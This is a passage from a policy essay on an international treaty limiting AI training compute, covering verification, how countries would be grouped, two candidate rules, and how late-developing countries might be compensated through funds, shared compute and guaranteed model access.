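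*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on technical mechanisms that do not yet exist at the standard required. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that some experts think such mechanisms could be developed in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while others think it is impossible. It suggests using simpler methods in the meantime, such as audit trails, and mentions neutral data centres that rival countries would build and guard together. Human inspectors would have to do much of the verification in the first years of a treaty, which makes their nationality more important.

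### Whether the treaty needs groups of countries

Neither a universal ceiling nor registration by cluster size requires country groups. Stauffacher argues that safety rules should depend on what a system can do rather than who built it, and that this would make them easier for rivals to negotiate. The treaty needs groups only for the two-majority vote and for deciding who pays.

Defining incumbents by a numerical threshold would work better than listing them by name. For instance, any country with more than 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power could count as an incumbent. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites 2025 data on which the United States and China would both qualify, and all other countries together had only about a tenth of the total. The secretariat could recalculate the shares every year and move countries into or out of the group automatically, whereas the climate convention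 requires their consent.

This rule would be hard to apply to the Gulf states, because foreign companies may own many of the chips on their territory. The treaty could count chips by location for inspections and by owner for payments and votes, though companies would then have a reason to hide ownership behind subsidiaries. Putting a country in the wrong group would matter less than it did in the climate treaties, because the country would pay too little or vote with the wrong side but could not train a larger model.

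### Two complete rules

The draft by Scher and colleagues is a complete rule designed for speed. A rule meant to win countries' consent could combine several of the choices above. It would set a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP for every country, lower it on a published timetable, and retire closed models above it within two years. The largest clusters would register first, and inspection teams would include people from third countries. The limit would expire after five years unless both groups voted to renew it, and the treaty would promise access to AI.

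The table scores both rules from 0 to 2 on each of the four questions a late developer would ask. The scores are rough judgements.

| Question | Built for speed | Built for consent |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives something up first? | 1: incumbents cancel runs but keep their models | 2: incumbents register first and retire closed models |
| Who decides? | 0: the United States and China | 2: majorities of both groups |
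| How long does it last? | 0: no end date, and leavers lose their clusters | 1: five years, but incumbents gain most if it lapses |
| What does the country get in return? | 1: some access to infrastructure, on terms still to be settled | 1: access promised in the same treaty, amount still to be settled |
| Total out of 8 | 2 | 6 |

The totals measure how much each rule would appeal to a late developer, not how safe it is. The first rule could take effect with two signatures, while the second might take years to negotiate. The first would also forbid much smaller training runs than the second.

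Wider membership makes up for the higher ceiling only if the permitted runs are safe enough. Suppose again that there are ten projects, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster if unrestricted. If the rule built for speed makes seven of them safe but three stay outside it, the total risk is about 6 per cent. If all ten accept the rule built for consent, the total risk is lower only if each project's chance of causing a disaster under the higher ceiling is below about 0.6 per cent. That chance would grow as training methods improved, unless the members voted to lower the ceiling fast enough.

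## What late developers could be given in return

Neither the rule built for speed nor the rule built for consent sets how much a late developer would receive for accepting a compute limit. Such compensation is usually called benefit sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, defines it as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic and wider social benefits. Governments and companies can share these benefits without a treaty, and nobody has yet offered them in exchange for a compute limit.

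### Inputs, access or money

People support benefit sharing for different reasons. Some want to help poorer countries grow faster or to help workers whose jobs AI takes over. Others want those countries to build and regulate AI for themselves. Governments of frontier states may want allies, customers for their companies, or cooperation on safety. These aims can conflict. If Washington paid for Kenyan hospitals to use an American model, patients might benefit, but Kenya would depend more on an American company.

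| What incumbents share | Examples | Attraction for the recipient | Safety risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs for building AI | Chips, cloud time, training for engineers, data, methods | It can build models that suit its own needs | More people can build dangerous systems, and competing developers may test less |
| Access to finished models | Subsidised subscriptions, discounts for software developers, open models | It does not have to train anything | Criminals can misuse the models, and nobody can recall an open one |
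| Money | A share of profits, foreign aid, dividends from AI companies | It chooses what to buy | Small, though money can buy chips |

Cloud time is safer to give than chips because the provider can check what customers run and cut off a dangerous project. Access to a hosted model is safer than an open-weight copy for the same reason. But in both cases, the supplier can also cut off a harmless customer.

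In some models of competition between AI developers, a leading state takes another risk by sharing its technology, because a state that had given up the race might then decide it could win. A compute limit that every country obeyed would reduce this risk, since no one could lawfully use the shared chips to train a model above the limit. The risk would return if the limit lapsed.

A country without engineers can do little with chips, and about a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access. In January 2025 a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Promising access at the normal price would therefore do little for most people there.

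### A lost model has no invoice

The ozone fund could calculate the cost of converting a refrigerator factory. That method doesn't work when a country cancels a training run, because the country has nothing to convert and no substitute to buy.

The chips for a 100-day training run on 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. If they last four years, the run would use up about $21 million of their value. If a limit forbade the run, the country could use the chips for something else, so there would be no extra cost under the ozone fund's rules.

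When a compute limit stops a country from building a model, the real loss is whatever the model would have been worth, which nobody can measure. The engineers might have failed, a foreign company might have given away a better model a month later, or the model might have started a national industry. A government negotiating for compensation would naturally say it had lost an industry, and no auditor could check that claim because the model was never built.

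Some costs of a compute limit can be billed directly, such as registering chips, hosting inspectors and moving small clusters to declared sites. A treaty could reimburse these, as the Montreal Protocol's fund did for the costs of phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals, and leave compensation for forgone models to negotiation. Inspections would then be funded even while governments disagreed about what a cancelled model might have earned.

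### An offer to a country with 10,000 chips

Suppose a country of 50 million people has 10,000 H100s and is considering a treaty that caps training runs at 10^25 FLOP. Its cluster would reach that cap in 29 days. Without the treaty, the country would do one 100-day training run a year, using about 3.5 times the compute the treaty allows. The dollar values below are based on invented assumptions, except for the $20 subscription price.

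| | Assumption | Value per year |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, cautious estimate | A few ministries would have used the larger model | $10 million |
| Loss, ambitious estimate | A national industry would have grown around it | $300 million |
| Offer: cash share | Frontier companies earn $200 billion a year and pay 1 per cent of it to late developers, which have 6 billion people and share it by population | $17 million |
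| Offer: guaranteed access | Free subscriptions for 500,000 teachers, nurses and officials | $120 million at the full price |
| Offer: shared facility | Ten days a year on 100,000 H100s, worth $2 per chip per hour | $48 million |

Guaranteed access is worth less than the full subscription price. If an open model could do three-quarters of the same work, the guarantee would add only about $30 million. All three offers together would then be worth $95 million, more than nine times the cautious estimate of the loss but less than a third of the ambitious one. The country's decision would depend mainly on how highly it rates its own prospects.

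For a country with this many chips, the shared facility's value depends almost entirely on whether the ceiling applies there. Ten days on the facility provide exactly as much compute as the cancelled 100-day run. If the treaty allowed larger runs there under joint supervision, the country could train the model it had planned, though it might not be allowed to take it home. If the ceiling also applied at the facility, the country could do three full runs at 10^25 FLOP, which it can already do at home in three months.

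Paying every late developer enough to cover the ambitious estimate, at the same rate per person, would take about 18 per cent of the companies' revenue, or $36 billion a year. If only ten countries had clusters of this size, paying each $300 million would cost $3 billion. But the cheaper scheme would give the poorest countries nothing and would encourage governments to buy chips before signing. A treaty could discourage this by counting only chips installed before negotiations began.

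Not every government would hold out for the larger sum. Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, points out that public debt is already high in much of the developing world, which leaves little room for costly AI industrial policies. Grigorian recommends that these countries concentrate on helping businesses use AI. A finance minister who agreed might prefer $17 million in cash to the right to train a larger model.

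### The money available by late 2026

In September 2024, a UN advisory body recommended a global AI fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". In July 2025, the secretary-general proposed an initial $1 billion to $3 billion, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). The money would help countries with almost no AI capacity get a minimum of skills, computing power, data and models within two to four years.

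António Guterres called for the fund again in New Delhi in February 2026 (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He said the $3 billion target was less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (Global Issues, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). In late November, a UN News story carried by allAfrica (2026) still described the fund as something Guterres "has proposed". He leaves office at the end of December.

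The UN does have a smaller and broader Digital Cooperation Fund, which supports AI governance along with other digital projects. Donors had committed $8.6 million to it by March 2026, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). The AI fund's target is about 350 times that amount. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates are among the existing fund's donors, so some late developers are already paying for others.

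Larger sums have been promised outside the UN. A summit on AI in Africa resolved in 2025 to create a $60 billion fund. In 2024 Microsoft and Abu Dhabi's G42 announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya, and the United States pledged $100 million for AI access and skills in developing countries. These announcements are not a reliable guide to what countries will receive, because the United Nations found that in several cases nobody had clearly identified where the money would come from. Even if the African fund covered all 54 countries on the continent, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might get nothing from the recent international schemes.

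If the UN met its $3 billion target and divided the money equally among the 92 countries it considers vulnerable, each would receive about $8 million a year for four years. India's AI mission costs about $250 million a year. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) reports that, after the June 2026 cut-off, Indian commentators debated a fund of 500 billion rupees (about $5 billion) a year. That is only a proposal, but one year of it would exceed the UN's target for the whole world.

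The proposed fund would also target the wrong countries if the aim is to secure agreement to a compute limit. It would begin with those that have the least AI capacity, which makes sense for reducing poverty. But India, Brazil and the Gulf states would give up the most under a low limit, and they would probably receive nothing. A treaty would need a separate offer for them.

Basic computing power may be cheap to provide. Speakers estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU hours a year, according to Digital Watch's session summary, *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access*. About 285 chips running all year would supply that. If they were H100s, they would cost roughly $9 million, excluding buildings and power. The true need is probably larger and will grow, since researchers who have never had a cluster do not plan projects that require one. Even ten times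 as many chips would cost about $90 million.

Several groups have proposed sharing such chips. Participants at the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November 2026 suggested regional pools of GPUs that would give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Third World Network reports that two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, want "a global facility for public compute" for researchers from developing countries, with a central hub linking research centres in different places. They addressed their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) to July's Global Dialogue in Geneva.

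Late developers also need people with the skills to use the chips. By the New Delhi summit, 14 countries, including India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and China, had nominated institutions for a new AI capacity-building network, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*. A compute treaty could fund skills training through such a network instead of setting up another organisation.

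To raise larger sums, the UN has suggested that technology platforms voluntarily donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the higher rate, raising $1 billion would take $2 trillion of transactions. A charge on airline tickets has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but governments impose that charge, whereas a technology company could stop donating after a bad year.

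### Can a late developer believe the promise?

Once a country stops training large models, its engineers find other jobs and its cluster ages. Restarting would take years, but a supplier can withdraw a hosted model overnight, as the June 2026 cut-off showed. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* warns that a country that plans around promised benefits could end up more vulnerable than before if a frontier state withdraws them. Conditions on a gift can also create dependence, for example if the recipient must use only the donor's cloud service or is barred from building competing models.

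Companies' promises can weaken too. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and directed any further profit to a non-profit. Reports in 2024 said it planned to abandon that structure to attract more investment. It is easier for a company to promise to share enormous profits before it has any. Supporters of a "windfall clause", under which companies would give away part of any exceptionally large profits, therefore want companies to make legally binding commitments early.

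Vaccine bonds show how donors could pay countries before they accept compute limits. Governments make legally binding pledges for 10 to 20 years. The World Bank sells investors bonds backed by those pledges and passes the proceeds directly to the vaccine alliance Gavi. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. At 4 per cent interest, a pledge of $50 million a year for ten years would raise about $406 million at the start. If a donor later stopped paying, it would be defaulting on its pledge to investors, and the recipient would already have its money.

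Early payment is risky because a country could take the money and then exceed the compute limit. Donors could instead put the whole sum in a joint account before the treaty takes effect and release it in yearly instalments after inspections. Donors could not take the money back on their own, and a recipient that broke the limit would lose the remaining instalments. The treaty would need a neutral body to decide whether a recipient had broken the limit.

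To help secure a late developer's access to a particular model, which money does not guarantee, the supplier could place an encrypted copy in a guarded data centre and divide control among itself, the recipient country and a neutral body. The model would run as long as any two of them agreed. If the US government ordered an American company to withdraw from Brazil, Brazil and the neutral body could keep the model available to Brazilian hospitals. If the model proved dangerous, the company and the neutral body could shut it down over Brazil's objections.

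Putting a copy under joint control would be less safe than keeping the model only on the company's own servers, since every extra copy gives thieves another target. A government might also seize the data centre, though encryption would make the copy harder to use. The copy would go out of date unless the supplier kept updating it. Joint control therefore suits a freeze better than an open race, because the best permitted model would change more slowly under a freeze.

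A country could instead sign contracts with companies in different countries. If each of two suppliers had a 10 per cent chance of cutting the country off in any year, and the chances were independent, it would have a 1 per cent chance of losing both in the same year. Over ten years, the chance of this happening at least once would be about 10 per cent, compared with a 65 per cent chance of being cut off if it relied on a single supplier. Two American companies would not provide this protection, since the US government could order both to stop. An American and a Chinese company might, unless the two governments ran the treaty together and agreed to punish the same country.

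Using several suppliers adds little danger as long as the models stay on the suppliers' servers. But a customer that can easily switch may choose the supplier with the loosest checks on use, so the treaty would need common rules against misuse.

**A right to leave.** The treaty could also release a country from the ceiling if its access stopped for, say, 90 days. A supplier state that wanted to preserve the limit would then have more reason not to cut anyone off. Of the four remedies, this one could harm safety most. If one cutoff released five countries and each started a project with an independent 2 per cent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 10 per cent. The right would also be of little use to a country that had lost its engineers or never had a large cluster.

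A safer version would keep the ceiling and either release money from the joint account or give the country control of its stored copy for permitted uses. The treaty would also have to distinguish unfair cut-offs from justified ones, such as cutting off a country whose army uses a medical model to design weapons.

Small countries also want to be able to cut off suppliers. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that the government should have a "kill switch" for foreign models and said that buyers must be able to stop using a model as a condition of the sale, allAfrica reports. A guarantee of access should therefore not oblige a country to keep using a model it no longer trusts.

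### Free models as the alternative

A late developer can download a capable model without accepting any of these offers. The best open models, most of them Chinese, are some months behind the strongest closed models. After the cut-off in June, some people in India called for the country to rely on open-source and Chinese models, according to Stan. A downloaded copy already provides much of the security that joint control is meant to create.

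Late developers that can use free models would have to be offered more to accept compute limits, because guaranteed access to a closed model is worth only as much as its improvement over the free one. This is why the worked example reduced the value of access from $120 million to $30 million. India already has free models, so Washington would have to offer it money, a say in the rules, or a closed model clearly better than the free ones.

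But open models also reduce what a country loses by accepting a ceiling. The UN's scientific panel argued in a brief, covered by Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), that countries can also build capacity by adapting open models at modest cost, using rented computing power and carefully chosen local data. The panel considers the effect of frontier models on whole economies still uncertain. If the panel is right, most countries would lose less from a ceiling on training than they fear, as long as they are still allowed to adapt existing models.

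To benefit from a model they can download, people need it to work well in their language. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that systems perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and that users can get around safety protections more easily in some of them. It recommends that countries build tests with native speakers. Paying for these tests, and for data in those languages, may be the best value in benefit sharing. It would make models more useful to people who speak Yoruba or Quechua and reveal safety failures that developers missed when testing in English. It would add little to a country's ability to build a dangerous system.

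A limit would also affect which models are released for free in the future. Chinese companies could still release new models the size of DeepSeek's V3 under a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP, but not under one of 10^24. They could improve their methods under either ceiling, so open models would probably keep getting better, but only as far as the permitted compute allowed.

A late developer can now expect an open model to match today's best closed model before long. Under a freeze, nobody could train a new open model to match closed models already above the compute limit, and a treaty might also forbid the owners of those closed models from publishing them. Malawi has no cluster and no plan to build one, but it would still lose something under a freeze. Compensation would therefore have to extend beyond the ten or so countries with 10,000 chips.

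Incumbents could reduce this loss by opening their older models as tests showed them to be safe, or by putting copies under joint control. A rollback would largely close the gap.

### Does payment buy only signatures?

A government can sign a treaty for the money without believing in the rule. If Kenya accepts a limit for $17 million a year, it has a reason to comply while the money lasts and to ask for more whenever the treaty comes up for renewal. A rival could offer more than those already paying. Benefit sharing can also become a form of pressure, since a country that depends on the payments cannot easily criticise those who make them. Nor would payments resolve the Democratic Republic of Congo's complaint about who writes the standards.

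Delegates raised a similar concern at the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July. The official summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), stresses moving beyond access to AI towards the capacity to develop, shape and govern it, and free subscriptions provide none of that capacity.

Supporters of payment can reply that compensation often helps make a rule fair. A city that takes a farmer's land for a reservoir owes the farmer the land's value, so the payment is not a bribe. Late developers would give up future models partly to protect people in richer countries, so they too could regard the money as owed to them. They would be more likely to do so if the treaty set the payment by a published formula and recipients helped control the fund. The ozone fund gave recipient countries half the seats on its committee and the power to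 block decisions.

The UN's proposed AI fund is weaker on both points. Contributions would be voluntary, so a country could not accuse a donor of breaking a commitment by giving less. The steering committee would include representatives of the beneficiaries alongside donors and UN bodies, but the proposal does not give the beneficiaries an equal vote. These terms may be acceptable for a charity, but if the fund were offered in exchange for a compute limit, donors would decide both what late developers must give up and what they get in return.
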